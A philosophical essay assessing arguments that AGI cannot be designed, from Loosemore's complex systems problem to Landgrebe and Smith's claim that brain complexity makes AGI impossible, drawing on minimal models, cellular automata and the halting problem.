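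By this standard, a merely described mind is weak evidence, because nothing has happened in it. Loosemore's comparison with an ecology is stronger, since ecologists have seen real ecologies change drastically after losing one species. But they can often explain why. On the Pacific coast of North America, sea otters eat the urchins that eat kelp, and where hunters wiped out the otters, urchins destroyed many of the kelp forests. Someone who knows this can think of other ways to keep urchins down. The case therefore shows that a competitive system can depend on an unlikely-looking part, but not that such a part could have a form nobody can work out from its job.

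### What the CB example takes for granted

Loosemore stipulated the point in dispute, that no tidy version of the CB system works. Schelling did not have to stipulate that the grid would segregate, because readers could run the model and see.

Even a working CB system would not establish that no cleaned-up version works, because that is a claim about every possible cleaned-up version. If experimenters removed a mechanism that looked useless and the system's intelligence collapsed, they would have shown only that the system fails when that mechanism is removed and not replaced. A redesign might still do the mechanism's job in another way.

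To rule that out, they would need a proof that covers a whole class of designs, such as Minsky and Papert's theorem. Minsky and Papert also guessed about networks their proof didn't cover, and that guess turned out to be too pessimistic. Loosemore had no proof for any class of minds, so his "no relationship" claim resembles their guess more than their theorem.

His description does establish a more modest point, that we can't infer the rest of a mind is noise just because nearly everything we observe in it is orderly. An engineer might make that inference, but in the CB story it leads to a false conclusion, and one coherent counterexample is enough to show that it's invalid. Real cases exist too. Many programmers have met an old line of code that seems to do nothing, yet crashes the program when someone deletes it.

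But few engineers would say that the conclusion follows with certainty. Most would say that removing apparent noise usually works, and one invented exception doesn't affect that claim. How much a bare possibility should change anyone's confidence is a separate question.

### Richmond's defence of Swampman

A defender of Loosemore might say that these objections ask too much of an illustration. *What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond, 2025) gives this kind of defence for Swampman, an imaginary creature produced by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He is a perfect physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Philosophers use Swampman against teleosemantics, the view that something counts as a representation because of its history of selection, such as natural selection. He seems to remember and plan, although he has no such history.

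Ruth Millikan and others replied that the members of a scientific kind are alike for a good reason, such as a common evolutionary history. Swampman resembles us only because philosophers invented him that way, so he is not an example of a creature with representations and cannot show what representation requires. A critic could similarly object that nobody has shown the CB system to be an example of a mind.

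Richmond accepts Millikan's point about examples but thinks Swampman can instead illustrate how scientists reason. He uses "illustration" in a narrower sense than Loosemore did. One takes a kind of explanation that works, imagines that some feature of the situation is missing, and asks whether the explanation would still work in the same way.

If one neuroscience laboratory received Davidson and another received Swampman, and neither knew which it had, both would use the same tests and scans, build the same sort of models and predict their subject's behaviour equally well. Richmond concludes that explanations in terms of representations do not depend on selection history, and he does not need to assume that Swampman has representations. Researchers who study how toads catch prey reason similarly when they use cardboard cut-outs. Cardboard is not prey, but if a toad responds to a moving piece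 of it as it would to a worm, the toad is probably not relying on the features of a worm that the cardboard lacks.

Loosemore's example fits this pattern fairly well. The engineer reasons by working out what a part does and then designing something to do it. The example removes any discoverable relation between what a mechanism does and what it looks like. Without that relation, the engineer cannot work out what part would do the job, however much of the system he understands. Removing a feature changes nothing in Richmond's cases, which suggests that the feature is irrelevant, but here it makes a great difference, which suggests that the engineer's method depends on the feature, even though CB units do not exist.

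Richmond adds two conditions from laboratory practice. When an animal can still perform a task after researchers have removed part of its brain, the researchers have to check that no other part has taken over and that they have not accidentally introduced something new. Richmond describes a study of depth perception by Hartle and Wilcox, who found that people could still judge depth without the cues that come from using both eyes. The experimental images turned out to contain other cues that a single eye could use.

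The CB example does poorly on both conditions. An engineer who cannot derive a mechanism from what it has to do can still try variations and keep whatever helps. Loosemore excludes this by adding that the search would be hopelessly long and that there might be nothing to find. These additions change the situation further, so a reader cannot tell which change makes the engineer fail.

Leaving out the additions would repair the story, but it would then support only the more limited conclusion that the usual way of designing AI needs either a discoverable relation between a system's job and its mechanism or a search method that works without one. That is a useful point about engineering, and it comes close to the "then" part of the complex systems problem. The "if" part is about minds, which Richmond's defence does not cover.

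## How far can one design speak for a whole class of systems?

Loosemore's story is a warning about real projects only if the class claim holds, that is, if many systems made of different parts share the CB system's key property. Counting the coins in one stranger's pocket reveals almost nothing about other pockets. A chemist, however, can learn the melting point of all pure gold bars by measuring one, because they consist of the same atoms bonded in the same way, and there is good reason to think that a bar's shape, age and owner make no difference. Generalizing from one model to a class likewise requires a mechanism that the members share and a reason why their differences don't matter.

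### Models that look nothing like their targets

A model can have both supports even though it barely resembles the thing it models. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, discuss a model of flowing liquid called the lattice gas automaton. Its particles move along the lines of a hexagonal grid by simple rules. Water contains no such grid, yet averaging the particles' motion over large regions gives the flow pattern of a real liquid moving smoothly through a pipe, with the speed highest in the middle and falling along a parabola to zero at the walls.

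Many philosophers would say that the model explains the flow because it shares certain features with water. Batterman and Rice think this doesn't explain why the flow pattern requires those features, why the other details make no difference, or why such different systems share the features.

Their answer uses a technique from physics called the renormalization group. A physicist replaces each small group of neighbouring elements with a single average element to get a coarser system, then repeats the step. Details disappear, and many systems that began very differently reach the same end point. Such systems form a universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite perhaps drastic physical differences. At the end, the particles in both the grid and the water still affect only their neighbours, and both systems still conserve quantities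 such as momentum and have certain symmetries.

In a more familiar example, the total of 100 dice and the number of heads in 100 coin tosses follow nearly the same bell-shaped curve, apart from its position and width. The central limit theorem explains why the difference between dice and coins hardly affects the curve's shape. The theorem's conditions also limit how far we can generalise, because the curve need not appear if the throws influence one another strongly or if a few enormous values can dominate the total.

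Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, doubts that Batterman and Rice have found a new kind of explanation. He asks why the grid explains the water, and not the other way round, if the two merely belong to the same class. He also suspects that membership of the class is just another common feature. A defence, *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one body of water. It adds that without a reason why the details don't matter, nobody could tell whether the match between grid and liquid was a coincidence. According to *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018), the renormalization group cannot by itself answer the three questions.

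This dispute is mostly about what makes something an explanation. Whoever is right, anyone applying a model's result to another system needs grounds for putting the two in the same class. Loosemore gave none for the CB system, and it would be hard to find any of the kind Batterman and Rice describe. Universality classes exist because large-scale behaviour is insensitive to most small details, whereas the CB system's intelligence collapses when someone removes a few obscure mechanisms. If details matter that much, we have no reason to expect a system with different details to behave the same way, and if they matter little, a cleaned-up version may work as well as the original.

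Loosemore could reply that the members of the class share the sensitivity, although each is sensitive to different details. Systems that are individually hard to predict can have a predictable feature in common. In the 1970s, for example, the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that many different equations pass from regular to chaotic behaviour through a series of doublings, and that the gaps between successive doublings shrink by the same factor, about 4.669. But Feigenbaum could calculate this factor, whereas the CB system has no equations to work from.

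Loosemore (2005) wrote in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a message to the SL4 list, that complex systems with enormously different local rules often show the same patterns of global behaviour. This would support his case for treating them as a class. It would also help the engineer he was warning, because if many sets of rules produce the same pattern, the engineer has to find only one.

Some philosophers are much more pessimistic about learning from minimal models. Fumagalli, in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, argues that considering such a model cannot by itself justify a claim about what is objectively possible for a real system. He uses "minimal model" more strictly than Batterman and Rice do, so his conclusion does not flatly contradict theirs. His minimal models do not resemble the world, obey no natural laws and isolate no real factors. The lattice gas is not minimal in this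 sense, since it conserves momentum, as water does. Fumagalli accepts that people can learn from other highly idealised models, including ones that leave out known causes.

Casini is more hopeful in *Not-so-minimal Models*. Using two computer models of asset prices as his test case, he argues that a model with few links to the world can still explain real events if it is externally valid, meaning that its results also hold outside the model. But studying the model alone cannot establish external validity. On either view, a reader of the CB story would need information about real minds before applying its lesson to them.

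### Neural networks and generic mechanisms

Artificial neural networks raise the same problem and are closer to Loosemore's subject. Their units are much simpler than brain cells, and critics have often said that we can learn little about the brain from such unrealistic networks. Stinson (2019), in *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models*, treats the lack of realism as idealisation, which scientists in other fields use on purpose. On her account, a network models a generic mechanism, described loosely enough that a computer program and a piece of brain tissue could both be instances of it.

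Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of roughly equal strength. If ten fail, the total falls by about 1%, whether the inputs are electrical signals or numbers in a computer. So a modeller who finds that a network of such units tolerates minor damage has some reason to expect the same of brain tissue that works by adding up many small inputs. The modeller still has to check that the tissue does work that way.

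The obvious generic mechanism in the CB system is competition. Many network models contain units that suppress one another, and so do brains, so competition plausibly links Loosemore's invention to real minds. But competition doesn't by itself produce the CB system's key property. In a simple network where every unit suppresses the others strongly enough, the unit with the most support silences the rest, and an engineer can predict this from the rules. The key property comes from Loosemore's further stipulation that a few mechanisms with no intelligible purpose keep the competition working, and that feature has no known counterpart in real systems.

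*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) gives two further criteria for deciding when a network describes a real mechanism. The description must be abstract enough to cover different brains but detailed enough to run, and researchers must match the model to a brain by the same principles they use to match one person's brain to another's. The second criterion is a sensible way to decide which differences matter, because a model should not have to resemble your brain more closely than your neighbour's brain does. Loosemore's description cannot run, so nobody could compare it with a brain in this way.

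### The four features

Loosemore's separate argument for the class claim does not mention CB units. He reasoned from a survey of systems that people already call complex, which he said share "tangled and nonlinear" mechanisms. Their low-level parts depend on one another in ways that nobody can write down as equations a mathematician would hope to solve.

On his own blog in April 2008, he named four features to look for in the way the parts of a system interact:

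- Memory: a part uses stored information about what it was doing earlier when it decides what to do now.
- Development, or adaptation: a part changes its character over time.
- Identity: the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not only on what type they are.
- Nonlinearity: the functions that describe the parts' behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so that the effect of two causes together is not the sum of their separate effects.

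Loosemore wrote that these four kinds of interaction were enough. He invited readers to look for any natural or engineered system whose components interact in all four ways, and predicted they would find none that anyone understood.

The second step is Loosemore's opinion that every serious proposal for an intelligent system contains such features somewhere. Some designers deny this, but he thinks they usually do so by not discussing how their systems develop, and that the features appear once they add mechanisms for learning and growth. He said that most AGI researchers, including Goertzel, were happy to agree.

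The combined argument is that systems with these features are nearly always complex, and designs for intelligence have these features, so intelligent systems are probably complex too. This is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it supports the if-part much better than anything in the CB story. It includes a proposed mechanism that the members of the class share, but no reason yet to think that their differences don't matter.

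### Two simple rules, and a third with all four features

Cellular automata are useful for testing this argument because anyone can work out what they do. The simplest ones consist of a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of on and off, and a rule lists the new state for each combination, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. Each rule is numbered by reading its eight new states as a binary number.

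Under Rule 128, a cell stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on. If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, the new state is the product of the three old ones:

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>(*t*) · *x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) · *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*t*)

Rule 128 is nonlinear. A single cell that is on by itself goes off at the next step, so three such cells far apart all go off, but three cells side by side leave the middle one on. Even so, the rule's behaviour is easy to predict. A block of *n* cells loses one cell at each end at every step, so its length after *t* steps is *n* − 2*t* until it vanishes. For any starting row, a cell is on after *t* steps exactly when it and every cell within a distance of *t* were on at the start, so we can work out the row after a million steps without running the rule.

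Rule 110 seems hardly more complicated. An "on" cell turns off only if both its neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on only if its right-hand neighbour is on. Yet Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Turing's result about programs therefore applies to it, so no general method can answer every question about what Rule 110 will eventually do.

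Both rules are nonlinear and have the same layout, so nonlinearity alone does not determine whether a system is predictable. Rule 110 is unpredictable without the other three features. Its cells are all alike, never change their rule and remember only their present state. This does not contradict Loosemore, who claimed that the four features together are enough, not that a system needs all four. Testing his claim requires a system with all four.

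We can build such a system from Rule 128. Each cell has its own limit on how many steps it can be on, such as two for one cell and seven for another, and it counts the steps it has been on. Below its limit, it follows Rule 128. When it reaches the limit, it switches to a rule that keeps it off whatever its neighbours do. The cells are as nonlinear as before, but they now have memory because they keep a count, identity because their limits differ, and development because they change their rule.

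The system is still entirely predictable. Let *k<sub>j</sub>* be the limit of cell *j*, and set it to zero for any cell that starts off. Then cell *i* is off from the following step onward:

*T<sub>i</sub>* = the smallest value of |*i* − *j*| + *k<sub>j</sub>* over all cells *j*

This is because a cell that goes off makes its neighbours go off one step later, their neighbours a step after that, and so on. In a block of nine with a limit of two on the middle cell and high limits on the rest, the middle cell goes off at the second step and the whole block has vanished by the third, instead of the fifth. A designer could use the formula to choose limits that make the block vanish at a particular time.

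So the claim that the four features are enough is false if taken literally. Loosemore could fairly answer that these cells barely develop and that their nonlinearity is not deep. In his comment on the 2008 blog post, he conceded that no fixed set of features always gives rise to complexity. He said only that we should strongly expect a system with a lot of them to have some regular behaviour that nobody can analyse. That claim is about how often such behaviour occurs, so supporting it requires counting cases.

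### How Loosemore chose his sample

Loosemore wrote about what we would find "if we were to take a census" of the systems people have described as complex, but he did not report a count. Even a completed census would be seriously flawed, because it would cover only systems already known to be complex. It could show that most complex systems have tangled parts, but the argument depends on the converse, that most systems with tangled parts are complex.

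Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a census of 100 complex systems finds the four features in 95 of them, and there are also 10,000 systems that are not complex. If only five of those 10,000 have the features, 95 of the 100 systems with the features are complex, and Loosemore's expectation about AI is reasonable. If 1,900 of them have the features, only 95 of the 1,995 systems with the features are complex, which is less than 5%. The census would give the same result in both cases because it covers only complex systems.

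Loosemore's April challenge was better because he started with the features and asked whether anyone understood the systems that had them. But nobody designed the systems a reader would think of first, such as ecologies and economies. Engineers usually avoid tangled parts because they are hard to analyse. Loosemore remarked that no engineer had ever tried to make one of these artificial systems produce an overall behaviour chosen in advance. If that were true, the record would contain neither successes nor failures.

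The second step of the argument, that designs for intelligence acquire the features, is easier to accept. A machine that learns from experience must store something and change as a result, and one that deals with particular people must tell them apart. But many kinds of useful software probably have these features for the same reason, so it is less likely that nearly everything with them resists design.

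For a test to be fair, someone would have to decide in advance how much memory or development a part needs before it counts, since a thermostat that logs yesterday's temperatures has a little memory. They would also have to decide what counts as understanding a system. A counterexample would then be a system whose parts clearly have all four features and whose overall behaviour its designers chose beforehand and achieved. It would still be unclear how much trial and error the designers could use, because nearly all engineers use some.

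### Porter's counterexamples

Ed Porter, a persistent critic of Loosemore on the AGI list, looked for counterexamples as soon as he read the April post. He was sure many AI systems had all four features and had worked roughly as their builders planned, although at first he could not name one. He soon suggested Soar and LIDA, two programs that apply a single general architecture to many kinds of problem. He later said other list members had sent him more examples.

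Porter's most interesting case was Google's search system. It stored an enormous amount of information, continually adapted its indexes, and distinguished individual users. Many of its decisions were nonlinear. Porter said it had run for about ten years and remained remarkably stable.

Loosemore replied that his claim was that nobody could extend narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks, into an AGI. He had never said that narrow AI could not work. He said researchers had been "mollycoddling" their programs by running them briefly in restricted settings and supplying the meanings of their symbols. The effects of complexity would take over only when a system had to manage by itself for a lifetime. He added that this matched the history of AI, in which systems failed when people made them operate more freely.

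Porter pointed out that this was a new limitation. The April post had invited readers to consider any physical or engineered system, with no exception for narrow ones. He also complained that Loosemore gave no way to estimate how large a system must be, or how much of each feature it needs, before design becomes impossible. Until someone supplied one, he thought, the theory added only "a greater degree of doubt" to the problem he already recognised of getting all the parts of a large AGI to work together.

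I find Porter's complaint about the missing threshold convincing, but his examples are weaker than he thought.

Loosemore's features concern how the parts of a system interact, but the individuals Google distinguished were its users, not parts of the system. Porter also conceded that his examples worked as planned "with a little experimentation thrown in". If the builders got their results mostly by trying things and measuring what happened, their method was close to the one Loosemore recommended.

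The limitation weakens the induction more than the examples do. If only a full AGI counts as a test, there were no relevant artificial systems to sample in 2008, because nobody had built one. The natural systems in the survey are not AGIs either. In that case, Loosemore was extrapolating from ecologies and economies to machines that differ from them in many ways, and he still had no reason to think those differences don't matter. Porter noted that the human brain keeps its own self-organisation under reasonable control, and that we understand many of the mechanisms involved. If so, the best-known intelligent system is a doubtful example of what Loosemore feared, although the fact that a brain works well is not evidence that anyone could have designed it.

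### Irreducible computations and unprovable programs

The 2008 blog post argued, like Loosemore, that intelligence involves complexity, but for a different reason. It relied on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for cases in which the only way to learn what a system will do is to run it. One example is a program that searches for the best plan among a great many. If its designer could predict the answer from the rules, the program would be unnecessary. Its result is therefore disconnected from its rules in one sense, yet the designer can derive the search method logically from the problem. On this view, the logical approach to AI produces the disconnect, so the disconnect cannot show that the approach fails.

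The blog's author then conceded that real problems are usually too large for a complete search, so a program has to take shortcuts and risk missing good plans. An exact method often follows from the description of a problem, but a good shortcut usually does not, so researchers may have to find one by experiment. The author ended by assigning the broad definition of the problem to logic and the hard practical cases to messier methods.

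Loosemore declined this help because he did not want to argue that intelligence is complex because planning is computationally difficult. He said someone could reply that planning programs keep improving and that he was merely pessimistic about the rate of progress. He wanted the argument to rest on the tangled low-level mechanisms alone. This kept his position distinct, but he gave up a fairly clear account of why design might be hard and relied instead on generalizing from a survey nobody had carried out.

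The objection that programmers write working software without a general way to predict what it will do came from a comment on this post. The commenter added that programmers can occasionally prove a subroutine correct, but not a whole system. The blog's author replied that computer scientists routinely prove things about algorithms, and the two agreed that finished software also needs extensive testing.

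Rule 110 helps to show what is right in the comment. No method predicts its behaviour from every starting row, but many rows are easy to predict. A row with every cell off stays that way, and a row with every cell on turns off at the next step and stays off. Programmers likewise do not have to predict every possible program, because they write ones they can follow and divide them into sections that affect one another in limited ways. Loosemore's best answer is that an adaptive mind would not stay within those limits, because it would keep rewriting the connections between its sections. That may be so, but it is a separate claim about minds that general results about computation do not establish.

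### Yudkowsky's ideal agent

In September 2005, Loosemore and Yudkowsky debated on the SL4 list whether a theory of perfect reasoning can guide the design of a real reasoner. Yudkowsky bet that he could describe how AIXI, given infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, revises the weights by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the best expected results.

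Loosemore answered with an analogy from astronomy. Followers of Ptolemy explained the planets' movements with epicycles, circles whose centres travel along other circles. They too could have met any challenge by adding more epicycles and still been wrong about what moves the planets. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison was backward, because ellipses are better than epicycles for being simpler, and Bayesian probability was the ellipse. If ellipses took too much computation, he added, an astronomer might have to approximate them with epicycles, but would do it better by knowing the true shape.

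Loosemore replied the next day, in *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), that he was talking about machines people could build and had never claimed there was a task an infinitely powerful Bayesian machine could not do. AIXI counts against the idea that intelligence as such requires inexplicable parts, since its definition contains none. But nobody can run AIXI, and adapting it to a real computer brings back the problem of finding good shortcuts. Yudkowsky had compared Bayesian theory to knowing how to measure an aircraft's lift, which helps an engineer but does not supply a design. On that reading, he was not assuming that the parts of a mind must work like the whole.

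Loosemore then made his inductive case in the voice of an imaginary complex systems researcher. The researcher argued that a complete Bayesian AGI would have to learn its own concepts and connect them to the world, and that the machinery for this would make it complex. In known complex systems the parts do not behave as the whole does, so a system that was Bayesian both in its parts and as a whole would be "an utter freak". The researcher challenged anyone who disagreed to build one and show it working.

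The argument is partly circular. Loosemore defined complex systems as those with no derivable relation between parts and whole, so a survey of complex systems could hardly find one with such a relation. Whether a Bayesian AGI would be a complex system remains open, and his only support for the claim that it would be was the argument from tangled mechanisms.

Some simpler systems are also Bayesian at both levels. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl developed belief propagation, in which each unit in a network stands for an uncertain fact and exchanges messages with its neighbours, following a local rule based on probability theory. If the network has no loops, the units together arrive at exactly the probabilities that a single Bayesian reasoner with all the evidence would calculate. Such a network does not form its own concepts, so it falls well short of what Loosemore asked for.

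When the network has loops, the guarantee no longer holds. A message can travel around a loop back to a unit and be counted again as new evidence, and the units may settle on wrong answers or never settle. This looks like the kind of trouble Loosemore expected from tangled parts. Yet engineers use the looped version to correct errors in mobile phone signals, and it works extremely well. Those who introduced such decoders in the 1990s had no proof beforehand that they would perform so well, and found out largely by testing them.

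## What changes when the brain's complexity is asserted as fact?

Loosemore thought human cognition was "almost certainly" partly a complex system, but he asked other researchers only to take the risk seriously. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith assert as fact that the brain is a complex system and conclude that AGI is impossible, by which they mean "not ever". They say machines with the general abilities of a crow are impossible too.

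### The premises

Their short version of the argument has five premises. They use "emulate" to mean imitating a system's behaviour with something else, here a computer program.

| Premise | Content | Kind | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's. | Conceptual | Nothing, since it fixes the meaning of a word |
| Only route | The only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. | Empirical, about every possible method | One working machine of another kind |
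| Prediction | Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. | Conceptual | One successful emulation without such a model |
| No model | Nobody can build such a model of a complex system. | Mathematical | One such model |
| Brain | The human brain and nervous system are a complex system. | Empirical | Evidence that they lack the defining features |

The last three premises imply that nobody can emulate the brain. If emulation is also the only route to AGI, then AGI is impossible. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

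The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument of the first. It adds a chapter on the status of physics and applies the argument to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

The brain premise is about humans, and by itself it implies nothing about machines that work differently. Loosemore generalized from one invented mind to all possible minds without an argument. Landgrebe and Smith support that step with their premise about the only route to machine intelligence, and much of their argument depends on whether it is true.

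### The evidence that the brain is complex

In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features by which Landgrebe and Smith identify complex systems. The elements and boundaries of such a system change over time, different kinds of element interact in different ways, and several of the basic physical forces act at once. The system is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over its possible states do not predict its path. An outside source of energy keeps it from settling down, and its interface with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so small initial differences can become large.

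Most of these are facts about brains. Nerve cells change their connections, for instance, and a brain deprived of energy dies within minutes. Chaos is more doubtful. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) cites modelling work and brain recordings which suggest that activity in the cortex is sometimes chaotic or weakly chaotic, but he notes that a brain working well may stay near the border between order and chaos. He grants the premise for the sake of argument.

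Landgrebe and Smith have weaker evidence that the brain can't be modelled mathematically. They point to the very large number of causes in living things, and to a standard neuroscience textbook whose 1,696 pages "contain almost no mathematics". But a textbook reflects what its editors thought students should learn, so it can't establish that something is impossible to calculate. Mathematics has also worked well for some parts of the nervous system. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2. Their equations are a long way from a model of a mind, and Landgrebe and Smith allow for exceptions in some areas of biology, but the result does show that the textbook is a poor guide to what can be calculated.

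It is also unclear how many of the seven features a system needs to count as complex. In a reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that one is enough. By that rule a double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, is complex because it is chaotic. Yet physicists have equations for it, and engineers have built machines that balance one upright by moving its base.

These machines work because they need to predict only a very short way ahead. Suppose that an error in the measured position doubles every second. After *t* seconds, an initial error *e* has grown to

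*e* × 2<sup>*t*</sup>

Over one minute, the error in a forecast grows by a factor of 2<sup>60</sup>, or about a billion billion, so chaos rules out long forecasts. Control is still possible because a machine can measure the rods again every hundredth of a second, and the error grows by only 0.7% between measurements.

If one feature is enough to make a system complex, the no-model premise is false. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a system is complex only if nobody can model it well enough for technology, and Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, observes that they come close to defining complexity that way. The no-model premise would then be true by definition, but the brain premise would assert the point in dispute, that nobody can model a brain. Loosemore's survey of complex systems was circular in a similar way. Simon restricts the argument to systems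 with all seven features. This is probably the fairest reading, but the no-model premise then needs a proof.

### "Cannot" and "cannot yet"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if a mathematical problem has no solution for reasons that don't depend on experience. When they call AGI impossible, they mainly mean mathematically impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

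Later work can overcome a technical impossibility, but not a mathematical one. The book's example of a technical impossibility was a controlled fusion reaction that gives out more energy than it takes in. In December 2022, a few months after the book came out, a California laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target, although the lasers themselves used far more.

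William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, argues that they claim mathematical impossibility but support only a weaker claim. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (there could not be one).

Their example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing's result rules this out, and a standard proof goes as follows:

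1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it *H*.
2. Write another program, *D*, that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
3. Make *D* do the opposite. If *H* answers "stops", *D* runs forever, and if *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops.
4. Give *D* its own text. If it stops, it runs forever, and if it runs forever, it stops. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

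The proof doesn't depend on how *H* is written, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the known types of mathematical model and explain why each falls short. Even a thorough survey of this sort cannot cover future methods. Rapaport points out that in places their own wording is limited to existing methods, as when they say that "any existing form of mathematics" will fail.

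They reply in the book that success would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. I think he is right. The opinion of great physicists is a good reason to expect the problem to be very hard, but it does not prove that solving it is impossible.

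Simon finds one passage that does attempt a general proof. The argument is that a computer is a logic system, meaning one that follows strict rules and whose behaviour people can predict. Any model running on a computer is then part of a logic system, and so can only model a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses a model with what it represents. A paper map can represent a mountain without being made of rock. The authors replied that a program's output may resemble a complex system's to some extent without the program being complex. But their own definition of emulation requires only resemblance in behaviour, so the dispute is over how close that resemblance has to be.

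Rapaport thinks that people who argue from the brain's complexity demand perfection. A self-driving car would be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a mathematical proof of safety. Models also have to leave things out to be useful, since a balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas would never manage to steer.

Landgrebe and Smith denied that perfection plays any part in their argument. They said we have no idea how to emulate, at any level of exactness, even a parrot looking for food in an unfamiliar situation. They wrote that the limit lies in the "(almost certainly biological) foundations of our mathematical skills".

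This answer deals with the charge of perfectionism, but it weakens the claim of mathematical impossibility. In the book, they said the impossibility does not come from any shortcoming of human brains. If the limit is biological, it applies to human mathematicians, and a different sort of mathematician might not share it. It also would not rule out people building a mind by some method that requires less mathematics.

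### Do people cope with complex systems?

Landgrebe and Smith also stress that people live among complex systems, such as the weather, markets and other people. Simon finds a separate argument here, which he traces to an article they published in 2021. He calls it the coping argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. There are complex systems that no computer model can predict accurately enough for the purpose at hand.
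2. People cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope only by modelling some of these systems that accurately.
4. Therefore our brains are not computers.

If a machine could cope only by such modelling, the same reasoning would rule out AGI.

Simon objects that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of these systems would, then people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will be raining on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so travellers pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market.

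"Cope" might instead mean getting by as well as people actually do. We do cope in that sense, but often by using rules of thumb, which a computer can also follow. For example, a person can pack for both kinds of weather without a forecast. The third step then loses its support. The argument seems to work only if a reader takes "cope" in the modest sense when agreeing that people cope and in the demanding sense when agreeing about what coping requires.

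The authors replied that the book does not make this argument, and they agreed that the argument is flawed. They also called its first premise false, presumably by mistake, since that premise is the book's central mathematical claim.

However, Landgrebe and Smith need some reason to think that a machine unlike a brain would fail, and without the coping argument they would have one fewer. They argue that every AI agent will have to cope with surroundings shaped by complex systems. This rules out other designs only if coping requires accurate models of those surroundings, which Simon disputes.

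### Copying a brain and building a mind

Simon makes a similar distinction about emulation. Forecasters cannot say weeks ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, chaos in your brain might prevent anyone from building a copy that would make all your choices, and someone who hopes to live on as a computer program may need such a copy. But an AI engineer needs only to build another mind of comparable intelligence, and the chaos would not show that to be impossible.

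His analogy is the SP-1200, an electronic instrument that musicians used in the 1980s. It could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, yet people made music with it. A sceptic who denied that this was music would have to show that the missing timing was essential to music, and not only to sounding like a human drummer.

Rapaport similarly distinguishes simulating a program, which means giving the same outputs for the same inputs, from emulating it, which also requires working in the same way. For example, two programs can sort a list of names into the same order by quite different steps. He says AI researchers mostly want the results of human thought and do not need to copy the brain's steps.

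### One alternative design

An invented design is a serious objection here, because the claim that brain emulation is the *only* route covers every possible method. One workable alternative would refute that claim whatever the brain is like, even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about all seven features.

In their introduction, Landgrebe and Smith give a mistaken example of physical impossibility. They state that no type of swimming object can make headway in a highly viscous fluid, and they cite the physicist Edward Purcell's scallop theorem. But the theorem applies only to swimmers whose movements look the same played forward or backward, such as a scallop that opens and closes its shell, because each half of the stroke undoes the other. Bacteria, for which water is effectively very thick, swim by turning corkscrew-shaped tails.

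In the same 1977 paper, Purcell also invented a swimmer with three stiff segments joined by two hinges. When it moves the hinges in turn, its cycle of shapes is not the same in reverse, so it travels. The example doesn't require a real animal, because the swimmer's motion follows from its shape and the laws of fluids.

To refute the premise that brain emulation is the only route, an alternative must be a design whose success others can check, as with Purcell's swimmer. Engineers must also be able to build it, since the premise is about engineering. The ideal agent AIXI contains no copy of a brain, so it shows that the idea of intelligence does not include brain emulation, but nobody can run AIXI or Loosemore's CB system. A working CB system that was not modelled on a brain would refute the premise, and so would a cleaned-up version that worked.

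Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when a rocket can reach it. The comparison shows that ruling out one method does not rule out all the others, though it does not show that AI has another method that works. Landgrebe and Smith say that they considered other strategies and rejected them, but a list of rejected strategies, like a list of failed models, does not rule out options that are not on it. Their premise is unproved, but without a working alternative it is not refuted either.

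### What each side has to prove

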